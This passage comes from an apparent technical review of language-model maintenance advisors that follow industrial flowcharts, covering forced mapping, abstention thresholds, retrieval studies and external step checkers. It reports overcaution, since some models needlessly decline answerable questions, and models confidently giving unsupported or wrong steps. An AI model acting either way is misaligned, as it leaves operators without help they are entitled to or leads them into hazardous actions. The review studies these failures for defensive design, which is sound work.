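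Loci drops an interpretation with a high score, asks the user about one with a medium score, and leaves the rest alone. In free-form conversations, it reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative. The tests assumed that asking the user always settles the matter, which is optimistic, because an operator who only glanced at the roller the first time may do the same when asked again.

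Morosini and colleagues' method has a more basic problem with off-procedure reports, because the right answer has to be on the list. If the drift comes from the failing bearing and the chart has no entry for bearings, the method would search for a misunderstanding among answers that were all correct. Adding "something this procedure doesn't cover" to the list might fix that, but the change would need its own test.

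Deleting the bad advice from the history, another possible repair, can do harm if the effects of that advice remain, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues. The paper also points out that the self-conditioning experiments inserted errors into text with no environment attached. Here the plant is the environment, so once the operator has isolated the drive, an advisor that no longer has N4 in its history has no record that the belt is stopped, and its next question may make no sense.

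### Why an approved step is hard to doubt

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations with less checking than is warranted. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Forced mapping makes both errors more likely: the operator cleans a roller that didn't need cleaning, and may also stop worrying about the squeal because the advisor's response to their report didn't identify it as a problem.

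Operators who look up the advice in the procedure will catch only invented steps, as would a program that checks whether each step exists. "Isolate the drive and clean the roller" appears word for word in the signed procedure. Finding it there makes the operator more confident, but doesn't show whether the step addresses what they reported. Gil de Avalle and colleagues call this an "illusion of authority". They propose it as a danger but did not test it on people, and their benchmark can't measure how often anyone would act on the advice, because its operators are scripts.

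Rossi and colleagues' Fincantieri study relies on operators to catch such errors by checking the sources, but none of its five research questions covers whether they do. Checking also wouldn't always reveal the error. With the two pump entries that have identical symptoms, an operator who opened either source would find the reported fault described exactly and would take that as confirmation.

An operator may well resist a wrong step, since they are standing next to the machine and can hear the bearing. Most of the nuclear crews described earlier skipped approved steps that would have cut off the reactor's water, so trained people do reject procedures that don't fit. But those crews had colleagues to argue with and plenty of control-room readings. In the oil and gas interviews, experienced technicians went wrong by trusting their own assumptions, and a plausible instruction from the manual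 could easily reinforce a wrong assumption.

The DiagFlowBench paper makes conflicting claims about how experience affects operators' reports. It argues in its introduction that seasoned operators draw on their knowledge of the equipment, so their reports stray further from the manual's wording, but in its discussion it argues that experienced or thorough operators sound more like the manual, so their reports get more forced mappings. The benchmark can't settle this because one model wrote all the operators' lines. If the second claim is right, the operators who get the most bad advice are also the best placed to spot it, which would limit the damage somewhat.

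A fairly simple experiment could measure the illusion. Researchers would give technicians a fault and a wrong recommendation, show half of them the manual page it came from, and count how many in each group carry it out. A third group could get an equally plausible step that isn't in the manual. If the citation matters, the group that saw the page should follow the advice most often.

Operators can also come to trust the system too little. Writing about fault diagnosis systems, Jung, Merkelbach and colleagues (2025) warn that failing to take the correct action can lead to unnecessary costs and increased hazards, and that operators may lose trust in the system. An operator who has followed two recommendations to clean rollers that were already clean may ignore the third recommendation, which could be the right one.

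### The conveyor job from report to record

At N1 the operator reports the squeal, and the advisor replies with N4. The operator locks off the drive, finds little to clean, wipes the roller anyway and reports "done". The only edge out of N4 is labelled "done" and leads to N6, return to service, so the advisor gives N6. That reply is correct by the benchmark's definitions, because the forced mapping of the squeal to N4 put the conversation on a path where every later step is on-procedure.

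The bearing starts turning again but is still worn. It may last for months. If it seizes, the roller stops and the belt drags across it. The dragging wears the belt and generates heat, which is dangerous if the line carries anything flammable.

The work order records that the operator isolated the drive, cleaned the roller and returned the line to service. Each entry is true and each step is approved, so a supervisor skimming it would conclude that the procedure was followed correctly. Comparing it with the chart would show that nobody had answered the questions about tension and build-up. The squeal appears only in the chat transcript. If the plant keeps only a list of completed steps, it has no record that anyone heard the squeal, and an accident investigator would start without that information.

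The record can also mislead other people. A system like Bosch's, which answers from past maintenance events, could store this job as a squeal fixed by cleaning the roller, then suggest cleaning to the next technician who reports a squeal.

### Detours, delays and hazards

Not every forced mapping is this costly. On the conveyor, the consequences could range like this:

| Consequence | Report and wrong advice | What follows |
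| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless detour | N1, squealing bearing: "Is material built up on the tail roller?" | A minute's look, perhaps close enough to notice the bearing |
| Delay | N1, squealing bearing: "Isolate the drive and clean the roller." | The line stops for nothing and the bearing goes on wearing |
| Hazardous step | N4, the bracket that holds the guard has snapped: "Return to service." | The belt runs with its guard loose |

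The harm a wrong step does depends more on the state of the machine than on the step itself. Here, the dangerous instruction is "Return to service", the most routine one in the chart. A delay can also become hazardous if the neglected fault is getting worse.

DiagFlowBench counts all three as one forced mapping each, and the published results don't show how many were extra questions and how many were things to do. About 27% of the nodes in its charts are decisions and 45% are actions, but the wrong steps would match those shares only if models chose evenly among the nodes, which they surely don't. The forced mappings behind Llama 3.3's rate of 15.7% could be mostly needless questions or mostly needless repairs. A plant would want to know which before preferring Llama 3.3 to a model that force-maps more often but only ever asks the operator to look again.

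## Getting the model to decline

An advisor should be surer of a step before naming it when a wrong step would do more harm. A needless question takes a minute of the conveyor operator's time, while a wrong "Return to service" can start a belt with its guard loose. An advisor that declined every report would be safe, but it would give operators no help.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests also gives an advisor its threshold. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) · *c* on average, which is above zero only if

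*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (*c* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is 19 times the reward, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

Declining does some harm when a line is stopped. If the model loses *d* points for declining and *c* points for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering drops to (*c* − *d*) / (1 + *c*), which is 0.90 for *c* = 19 and *d* = 1. A plant could also set *c* separately for each step. "Is material built up on the tail roller?" only requires the operator to look, so an advisor could reasonably give it at *p* = 0.6 and still refuse to give "Return to service" at *p* = 0.9.

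An advisor's handling of this trade-off can be measured by its coverage, the share of reports it answers, and its error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. In an invented set of 100 reports, the procedure covers 80. The advisor names a step for 76 of those 80, correctly for 70 of them, and for 8 of the other 20. Its coverage is 84%, and 14 of its 84 answers are wrong (6 on covered reports and all 8 on the others), an error rate of 17%. It declined 4 of the 80 covered reports, so its over-abstention rate is 5%. A higher threshold would normally lower both coverage and the error rate.

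### An instruction to decline

The cheapest method is a sentence in the prompt. In DiagFlowBench, a prompt that offered declining as a choice removed roughly half of the forced mappings. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, measured how far an instruction goes when a model answers from retrieved passages. They gave 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and they refused 0.3% to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Six of the twelve are below:

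| Model | Declined, insufficient passages | Declined, sufficient passages | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 60.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.3% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.3% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.3% | 3.0% | 14.3 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4 |

A model that declined at random would have the same rate in both columns, so the difference shows how well a model recognises a gap. Qwen3-0.6B declines fairly often, but almost as often with sufficient passages as with insufficient ones. The test may be a little unfair to all twelve models because it cut each passage at 1,600 characters, which could have removed the answer from some of the sufficient cases, and limited replies to 24 tokens, which left no room to reason.

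Larger commercial models decline more reliably, but the most cautious of them can also decline answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 54 Japanese questions that can be answered from a set of documents and 60 that can't, along with English translations of both. Models had to answer from the documents or state that they couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions in both languages, but it also wrongly declined the most answerable ones, 25.9% on average.

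By the published rates, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined 58 of the 60 unanswerable questions in English, and GPT-5 declined 56. But Claude also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions, compared with 5 for GPT-5, so two extra correct refusals came with 15 extra needless ones. If all 15 answers would have been right, that trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. In Japanese, three extra correct refusals came with six extra needless ones, so the harm need only be more than twice the good. The question set is small and the models date from 2025, so the exact ratios shouldn't guide the choice of model.

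### Which gaps models notice

The models tested in DiagFlowBench easily declined unrelated questions but were much worse at declining to answer about symptoms close to those the procedure covers. The retrieval studies partly support this, but they suggest that how close the topic is matters less than whether the text contains something that could pass for an answer.

Getting a model to decline is easiest when the retrieved passages are plainly irrelevant. As a control in *In RAG We Trust?*, a study of tampering with retrieved text, Fasolino (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B three true passages on other subjects and told it to answer only from them. The model abstained in all 147 runs, compared with 12.2% of runs with untampered passages that the search had found. When it had no passages and was allowed to answer from its training, it was right 83.7% of the time, so it often abstained on questions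 it could have answered. The runs cover only 37 different questions and one model.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the same model, compressed in the same way, and two others of similar size. Here the passages were on topic, and a search had ranked them highly for the question, but none contained the answer. With an instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of these questions on either of two datasets. Without it, the models still answered fewer than 4% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The reply format probably helped, because every reply had to include a field set to either "answer" or "abstain".

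Setiawan then put a false answer into one passage. In one example, a passage about who sang a song names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The models, still told to abstain, now answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those responses gave the false answer. They had also been told to answer from the passages, and one passage did contain an answer, so it is harsh to call this a failure to abstain. The result does show that the instruction to abstain gets a model to consider whether the text is sufficient but not whether it is true. If an outdated procedure gives a clear but wrong step, telling the advisor to decline won't help.

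With missing evidence, Setiawan's models almost never answered, while those that Chen and colleagues tested answered at least 40% of the time. The most likely reason is how much evidence was missing. Setiawan removed every passage that supported the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues often removed only one fact needed for the answer. They illustrate this with a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, only the year is missing. Some of their other cases pair a passage with a question written to look answerable from it.

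The two studies also used different models and reply formats, so this explanation isn't proven. Breaking down the 12 models' results by kind of gap would test it, but Chen and colleagues publish only the totals.

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) studied gaps where the missing item resembles items the documents cover. They used the video game *Minecraft*, whose wiki pages carry dates. The search covered the wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 have answers there and 300 concern things added later. One of the 300 is about how much protection copper horse armour gives, and the pages the search returns list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

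Across 27 models, 13 of them run both with and without written reasoning, models correctly abstained an average of 17.1% of the time without a search and 56.4% with one. Allowing up to two more searches lowered that rate to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After further searching, it answered from a real passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube, which is the retrieval version of forced mapping.

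Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra passages or the prompt for further searches caused the drop. A second search is still worthwhile when an operator may be on the wrong chart. But each search gives the model more passages that nearly match, so a plant should measure refusals after the last one.

Each *Minecraft* question also comes with a short scene, such as a player riding across the plains and jumping a fence. Removing the scenes raised correct abstention in all ten models tested this way. Operators often describe a scene too. "I'm at the tail roller, just cleaned it, and now the bearing's squealing" gives a model much more familiar material to base an answer on than "the bearing's squealing" alone.

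When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists, so it gives 0 points of protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and counted it separately. It made up 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions after one search. Such a reply sounds like a refusal, but it makes a claim about the world that the documents can't support. The closed-world assumption can lead to the same mistake. An advisor can tell the operator that the procedure doesn't mention a second emergency stop, but saying "this conveyor has no second emergency stop" could be false and dangerous.

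DeclineCraft and DiagFlowBench share five models, going by their names. The last two columns are for a single search:

| Model | Abstained, DiagFlowBench | Abstained correctly, DeclineCraft | Attempted answerable questions, DeclineCraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0% | 73.7% with reasoning, 87.7% without | 96.0% with reasoning, 78.7% without |
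| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 64.9% | 58.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54.7% | 60.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 27.4% | 60.5% | 98.0% |

Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash led in both. Qwen3 30B was by far the worst on procedures but slightly better than the much larger Qwen model on *Minecraft*. Some of that difference may come from DiagFlowBench's prompt, which required a next action on every turn. In any case, a good refusal rate on factual questions doesn't guarantee a good one on flowcharts.

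### Testing the passages before answering

Instead of relying on the model's own restraint, a developer can test whether the passages are sufficient before the model sees them. Chen and colleagues built a scorer called RINSE for this. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state, after reading the best five passages together, resembles its state on sufficient ones. The score for a question *q* and a set of passages *E* is

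*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> (*h*<sub>*r*</sub>(*q*, *E*) − *ĉ*<sub>*r*</sub>(|*E*|) − *μ*<sub>*r*</sub>) / *σ*<sub>*r*</sub>

where *r* runs over the three checks and *h*<sub>*r*</sub> is the raw result of each. The term *ĉ*<sub>*r*</sub> corrects for the number of passages, because larger sets score higher whatever they contain. Subtracting the mean *μ*<sub>*r*</sub> and dividing by the spread *σ*<sub>*r*</sub> puts the checks on one scale.

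Chen and colleagues tested how often a method scores a case with enough evidence above a matching case without enough. Guessing would get 50%. RINSE reached 83.7% over six datasets, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna when asked directly whether the evidence was enough. GPT-6 Luna gave both cases in a pair the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each of these ties counted as half right.

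A good ranking turned into only a modest safeguard. When RINSE decided whether the 12 models should answer at all, the share of insufficient cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. Whether that helps depends on how common gaps are. Let *s* be the share of questions with insufficient evidence, and assume every answer lost on sufficient evidence was right and every answer avoided was wrong. The test then pays off when

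12.5 · *s* · *c* > 7.8 · (1 − *s*)

With *c* = 1, the test is worth having only if more than 38% of questions lack evidence, but with *c* = 19, just over 3% is enough. A help desk might therefore reasonably leave the test out, while a plant with dangerous steps would include it.

The study also found that, on one dataset, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but from unanswerable questions written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time. A plant that tests its advisor with unrelated questions, such as ones about the key to the stores, will therefore overestimate how well the advisor handles questions that are on topic but that the procedure doesn't answer.

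### Confidence thresholds

The rule *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*) needs a value for *p*. Possible estimates include the confidence a model states, the probability it assigns to its own words, and how closely several answers to the same question agree. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that start from a generated answer. On average, the methods ranked the sufficient case above the insufficient one only 56% to 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a dataset of invented news, which no model could have learned in training, all four fell to between 50.3% and 52.0%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a larger one might give more useful estimates.

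Conformal methods don't take the confidence score at face value. They set the threshold from past cases so that a chosen error rate holds. Suppose a plant wants its advisor to name a step for at most 5% of off-procedure reports. It collects 99 such reports, records the advisor's confidence in the step it would have named each time, and sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest. In general, with *n* past reports and a permitted rate α, the threshold is the value at position

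*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 95th value. The 99 values leave 100 gaps that a new report's confidence could fall into, all equally likely if the report resembles the old ones. Only five of those gaps lie above the 95th value, so the advisor names a step for at most 5% of such reports.

The guarantee holds on average over reports like those collected. It can fail for a new machine or a new shift with different habits, and it does not guarantee any level of coverage. If the confidence scores can't separate on-procedure reports from off-procedure ones, the same threshold also lets through only about 5% of the reports that the advisor should answer. The confidence scores above did poorly, so the loss of coverage could be severe. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented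 Generation Systems*, recommend conformal abstention for models that answer when they should decline, but give no results for it.

Setiawan tried checking the model's answer from the passages against its answer from memory. One version declined if the two answers differed. The other declined if any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both kept the first answer when the model had no confident memory to compare with. These are averages over three models and two datasets:

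| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with the right passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Decline if the two answers differ | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The two comparisons caught most of the misleading passages but greatly reduced coverage. They would be even less useful for a plant's own procedures, because a model normally hasn't been trained on them and so can't check them against memory.

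### Training a model to abstain

The usual training gives a model no credit for declining, so several teams have changed the reward. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took questions with known supporting passages and, for half of them, replaced those passages with others that various search methods had returned. The model had to mark each reply either as based on evidence or as based on its own knowledge because the evidence was insufficient. A reply in the wrong format scored 0, a correctly formatted reply with the wrong mark scored 0.5, and one with the right mark scored 1.5. Replies that correctly marked the evidence as sufficient also earned a bonus *b* for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

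These numbers imply a threshold. If the evidence has probability *p* of being sufficient, answering earns 0.5 + *p*(1 + *b*) on average and declining earns 0.5 + (1 − *p*). Answering is the better choice when

*p* > 1 / (2 + *b*)

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 with no bonus and 0.33 with a bonus of 1. This reward therefore cannot train a model to answer only when it is 95% certain. A plant that wanted such a high threshold would have to add a penalty for answering without support.

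Zhao and colleagues compared trained models with the same models given three worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of answerable questions answered correctly and the share of unanswerable ones correctly declined:

| Model and source | Answered, prompted | Answered, trained | Declined, prompted | Declined, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, research papers | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
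| Qwen3 4B, Wikipedia | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, research papers | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

On research papers, both models learned to decline far more often with little loss in performance. On Wikipedia, the prompted Llama model had a correct refusal rate of 89.2%, largely because it was too cautious. It correctly answered barely a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Training corrected this but made the model too willing to answer, which halved its correct refusals.

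These figures count a reply as "declined" even if it contains an answer, as long as it also includes a warning. That is reasonable for a factual quiz, but a maintenance advisor that says "the procedure doesn't cover this, but try cleaning the roller" is still giving an unsupported instruction, and a busy operator may follow it despite the warning.

Other training has mostly made models decline more unanswerable questions but also answer fewer of the answerable ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B with an earlier method, Trust-Align. The resulting model declined 96.6% of the unanswerable Wikipedia questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern in a published Trust-Align model with 3 billion parameters. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built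 from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Chen and colleagues object that such training teaches a model which questions it can answer from its own knowledge, not whether the passages it was given are sufficient. That seems right for methods that reward only the final answer, but less so for GRACE, whose reward depends on whether the supporting passages were present. Chen and colleagues' practical objections apply to all of these methods. A plant has to repeat the training for every new model, and it often can't train a commercial model this way at all.

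### From single questions to procedures

Almost all of these tests consist of one factual question from the user and one reply based on a document. At a flowchart step, the question comes from the document instead, such as "Is belt tension in the marked range?", and the operator's report is the evidence for answering it. A sufficiency test could check whether a report like "the tail roller bearing is squealing" is enough to answer the tension question, which it isn't. That would be close to the entailment test used for DiagFlowBench's labels, but none of the retrieval studies tried it.

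The current step matters for the same reason. A test that compared reports with the whole chart would count the earlier report of muck at N1 as covered. The test would have to take into account which step the conversation has reached, and the scores described above don't.

Over-abstention also accumulates over a job, which tests on single questions don't show. If an advisor wrongly declines 5% of valid reports, independently each time, the chance of at least one needless refusal in ten turns is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Operators who get a needless refusal in two jobs out of five will soon look for a way around the advisor. A plant therefore needs a much lower rate per turn than a question-answering service does, or refusals that barely interrupt the operator's work.

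The broad pattern probably carries over to industrial procedures. A clear instruction to decline helps, and models detect a complete absence of evidence more easily than one missing piece. A separate component can also check a proposed step after the model has chosen it, which doesn't rely on the model to decline.

### What a refusal should contain

The loss from declining, *d* in the first calculation, depends partly on how the advisor words the reply. "I can't help with that" gives the operator no way to deal with a squealing bearing. A more useful reply at N1 would be, "This procedure doesn't cover a squealing bearing. Tell the maintenance lead before you go on. We're still at the belt tension check."

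The first sentence names what is missing, so the operator knows that the advisor understood the report and doesn't need to rephrase it. It can also mention what the document does cover. In Thakur and colleagues' example of a correct abstention, Gemma 4 31B writes that the text "only lists leather, iron, gold, and diamond variants". A technician who reads a similar list of fault codes can see at once whether they misread the display.

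If the model names a person to contact when it declines, the operator knows what to do next. The plant has to supply that name or role for each procedure, because the model may otherwise invent one. If the operator reports a loose guard, the model should also pause the procedure until that person replies, but it can continue if the issue is the key to the stores.

Keeping the operator's place in the procedure lets them resume without starting again, and it preserves the "yes" in a mixed report like the one about the loose guard. Keeping the place is easy if a program outside the model stores the current node. DeclineCraft gives a bare "I don't know" the same credit as a reply that does all of this, so a model can score well on it and still leave an operator stuck.

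## Checking each step outside the model

A separate program can check each step the model proposes before the operator sees it, and hold it back if it fails, so a plant doesn't have to rely on the model to decline. How much this helps depends on what the program tests.

### What the usual checks test

An existence check looks up the proposed step in the procedure. A citation check confirms that the answer names a source and that the source contains the step. A permitted-move check confirms that an edge leads from the current node to the proposed one.

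Suppose the conveyor operator reports the squealing bearing and the model answers with N4, "Isolate the drive and clean the roller". The table shows what happens at N1, the tension check, and at N2, the check for material on the tail roller. Most of the rest of this section is about the check in the last row.

| Check | N4 proposed at N1 | N4 proposed at N2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The step exists | passes | passes |
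| The cited source contains it | passes | passes |
| The move is permitted | stopped | passes |
| The report entails the edge's label | stopped | stopped |

N4 is in the procedure, so a move to N4 passes the first two checks at both N1 and N2. The permitted-move check rejects it at N1, where the only permitted moves are to N2 and N3. At N2, the edge labelled "yes" leads to N4, so the check allows the move and the operator cleans a roller in response to a squealing bearing.

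*VReAct* (2026) uses the word "gate" for a check written as ordinary program logic, such as a test of whether an item belongs to a set. A gate always returns the same result for the same input, but it misses any error that its rule doesn't cover. The permitted-move rule covers only which steps can follow which, and doesn't take into account what the operator said.

Gil de Avalle and colleagues count the forced mappings but do not report their distance from the current node, so the number that land on a neighbouring step is unknown. Many probably do, because the prompt told the models to follow the graph's edges, whereas a model choosing at random among the 31 nodes would seldom pick a neighbour. Rerunning the benchmark and counting the neighbouring steps would show how many forced mappings a permitted-move check would catch on its own.

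The permitted-move check also blocks some correct advice. For example, an operator at N3 who admits to reading the wrong gauge should return to N2, but no edge leads from N3 to N2.

All these checks depend on knowing which node the model's sentence refers to, which is hard to tell from free-form text. The model can return the node's number along with the sentence. The sentence may still not match the node, so it is safer to show the operator the node's approved wording as well.

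### Testing the report against the current step

Gil de Avalle and colleagues argue that a check must compare the operator's report with the active node and its edges, and they call for an external layer capable of "strict contextual entailment". They don't build one, but their definitions are precise enough to write it down:

1. Take the report *o*, the current node *v* and the labels *L*(*v*) on the edges that leave it.
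2. Test whether the report entails each label, and collect the ones that pass: *P* = {ℓ ∈ *L*(*v*) : *o* ⊨ ℓ}.
3. If *P* contains exactly one label, move along that edge.
4. Otherwise stay at *v*, and either ask the operator to clarify or refer the report to a person.

The report of a squeal entails no label at N1 or N2, so *P* is empty and the conversation stays where it is. "Needle's well below the green band" entails only the "no" at N1, so the program moves to N3. "It's about where it usually is" entails neither label but is plainly about tension, so asking again makes sense. A referral makes more sense for the squeal, because rephrasing the report won't turn it into an answer about tension.

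Someone has to expand the labels into full statements, such as "Belt tension is in the marked range" for "yes", because nothing an operator says entails the bare word "yes". The fifty DiagFlowBench charts contain 421 decisions with at least two branches each, so this takes at least 842 statements. The work is dull, but it also reveals which questions are vague.

When exactly one label passes, the program can determine the next step without the model's proposal, so the model is needed only for the wording. FloCA, which keeps the flowchart in an external program, already moves through the flowchart this way. A plant could still compare the model's proposal with the program's result and stop whenever the two disagree, though it would then stop more often.

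The closest existing tool to a ready-made checker is the prompt that Gil de Avalle and colleagues used to screen off-procedure reports, though they used it only while building the benchmark. Given the text of the current step, the labels and the operator's words, a model judges whether any label is entailed and gives a reason. For live use, the model would also have to identify the entailed label. Nobody seems to have published results for such a check on off-procedure reports in a flowchart.

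### Compound reports, jumps and corrections

"Tension's in range, but the tail roller guard is hanging off" entails exactly one label, so the rule moves to N2 despite the loose guard. A check that only tests for a matching label will miss any problem the labels don't cover.

One fix is to split the operator's report into separate claims and check each against the labels. "Tension's in range" matches a label but "The guard is hanging off" does not, so the program records the tension answer, holds the next step and refers the problem with the guard to someone. But operators also say things like "Tension's in range, and it's boiling in here", and a program that refers every unmatched remark will soon become a nuisance. It also needs to test whether an unmatched claim concerns the condition of the equipment or anyone's safety, and that test can go wrong too.

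To handle a jump, the program has to store what the operator reported. If the operator at N1 reports muck caked on the tail roller, the report matches no label at N1 but would match one at N2. The program could test the report against labels further down the chart, keep any match, and continue with the tension question. When the conversation reaches N2, the advisor can say, "You mentioned muck on the roller. Is it still there?" It shouldn't move straight to N4, because nobody has checked the tension.

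To handle corrections, the program needs to run the same search backward through the chart. If the operator says "I read the wrong gauge. Tension's fine" at N3, the reply doesn't match the only label there but matches one at N1, so the program can go back to N1 and continue to N2. But checking more labels makes a false match more likely, so when the match is elsewhere in the chart, the program should probably ask the operator a question rather than move.

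### When the checker is another language model

Testing entailment requires understanding language, so the obvious checker is a second language model. It will sometimes be wrong.

For example, DiagFlowBench's screening model passed the cracked-insert report described earlier as entailing no label, although the first half of the report was a plain "yes". In a plant, this error would have been lucky because it would have kept the conversation on the cracked insert.

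Gil de Avalle and colleagues say validation can't rely solely on generative models prone to the same lexical biases as the advisor. A plant could instead use a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier also learns from patterns in words, so the plant would have to test it on its own operators' reports before assuming it was less biased.

The choice of model also matters. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a gate compiled from a written policy with a language model that read the dialogue and approved or refused each change the agent wanted to make. With a locally run model, the verifier succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, 16 percentage points below the gate. In another configuration, the two didn't differ significantly in task success, but the verifier required 347 extra model calls over 250 simulations and added 74% to the running time. This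 dependence on the model is a problem for plants that keep their documents on their own computers, because they have the least choice of verifier. The gate could enforce only rules that someone had stated exactly, so it couldn't check whether an operator's report answers a particular question.

*SAGE* (2026), which evaluates dialogue agents after the fact, first runs exact rules and other cheap tests, which settle 81% to 91% of its criteria without a paid model. An optional model judges some of the rest. It receives one criterion and the shortest relevant piece of evidence, and may answer true, answer false or abstain. A plant's checker could use the same format and ask the operator when the model abstains, instead of guessing.

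*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with 25 exact gates and a language model as critic. The critic can confirm or discard doubtful findings but can't overturn definite ones. On the conveyor, a model could likewise help interpret an operator's report but could never approve a move that the chart forbids.

The car system ignores a check that crashes, so that a broken check can't block a good reply. That choice doesn't suit a maintenance advisor in a plant, where a crashed check before "Return to service" should stop the step.

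### FlowAgent's controllers

FlowAgent is a tested system that checks an agent's steps before and after the agent chooses them. Shi and colleagues write each workflow in a mixture of code and ordinary language, and list each step's preconditions, the steps that must come first. In the hospital booking example, the agent can't look up a department until it has checked the hospital, and can't announce a booking until it has tried to register one.

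When the user sends a message, the pre-decision controllers identify which steps can't be reached and pass this information to the model. This control is soft because the model may ignore the information. The model then proposes a reply or a tool call, which the post-decision controllers accept or refuse. After a refusal, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The published algorithm doesn't specify what the user receives if every attempt fails. An industrial advisor should bring in a person in that case.

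Preconditions are looser than edges because they allow any step whose prerequisites are complete, including one the agent has already taken. When a user switches from Hospital A to Hospital B, the agent checks the hospital again. On the conveyor, N1 would have no preconditions, so the operator who read the wrong gauge could always return to N1.

The loose preconditions also let errors through, because they require only that an earlier step has run, whatever its result. If N4, the cleaning step, requires N2 and the operator has answered "no build-up" at N2, the controller would still allow the cleaning. In FlowAgent, the rule for which result leads to which step is in the workflow text, and the controller does not check that the model follows it.

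Shi and colleagues compared FlowAgent with ReAct, a well-known method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. Here ReAct had the workflow in natural language. All figures are percentages for GPT-4o, and STAR and SGD are public dialogue datasets:

| System and data | Success, ordinary | Success, with departures | Subtasks, ordinary | Subtasks, with departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
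| FlowAgent, in-house | 67.72 | 32.01 | 85.12 | 75.20 |
| ReAct, in-house | 62.50 | 18.03 | 80.33 | 72.20 |
| FlowAgent, STAR | 42.78 | 10.21 | 80.42 | 52.31 |
| ReAct, STAR | 40.17 | 4.55 | 78.33 | 43.59 |
| FlowAgent, SGD | 32.79 | 7.16 | 84.21 | 56.64 |
| ReAct, SGD | 34.62 | 3.31 | 82.44 | 49.42 |

FlowAgent coped better than ReAct with departures from the procedure. On the in-house data, it kept 47% of its ordinary success rate, while ReAct kept 29%. The paper claims only a "slight decline" for FlowAgent, but that is accurate only for its in-house subtask figures, and ReAct's fell by slightly less. On STAR and SGD, FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than three quarters and its subtask figures by about 28 points.

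The comparison doesn't show how much of FlowAgent's lead comes from the controllers, because FlowAgent also uses a different workflow format. Shi and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the controllers in turn, which should show how much they contribute. They describe it as covering conversations with departures, but they report 57.26% success for the complete system on the in-house data, which doesn't match the result for either model in either main table. The paper doesn't name the model used in the ablation or explain the difference.

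One possible reason is that the ablation used a smaller sample, perhaps about one conversation per workflow. STAR has 24 workflows and SGD has 26, and several of the percentages fit samples of about that size. For example, 20.83% is 5 out of 24, and 7.69% is 2 out of 26.

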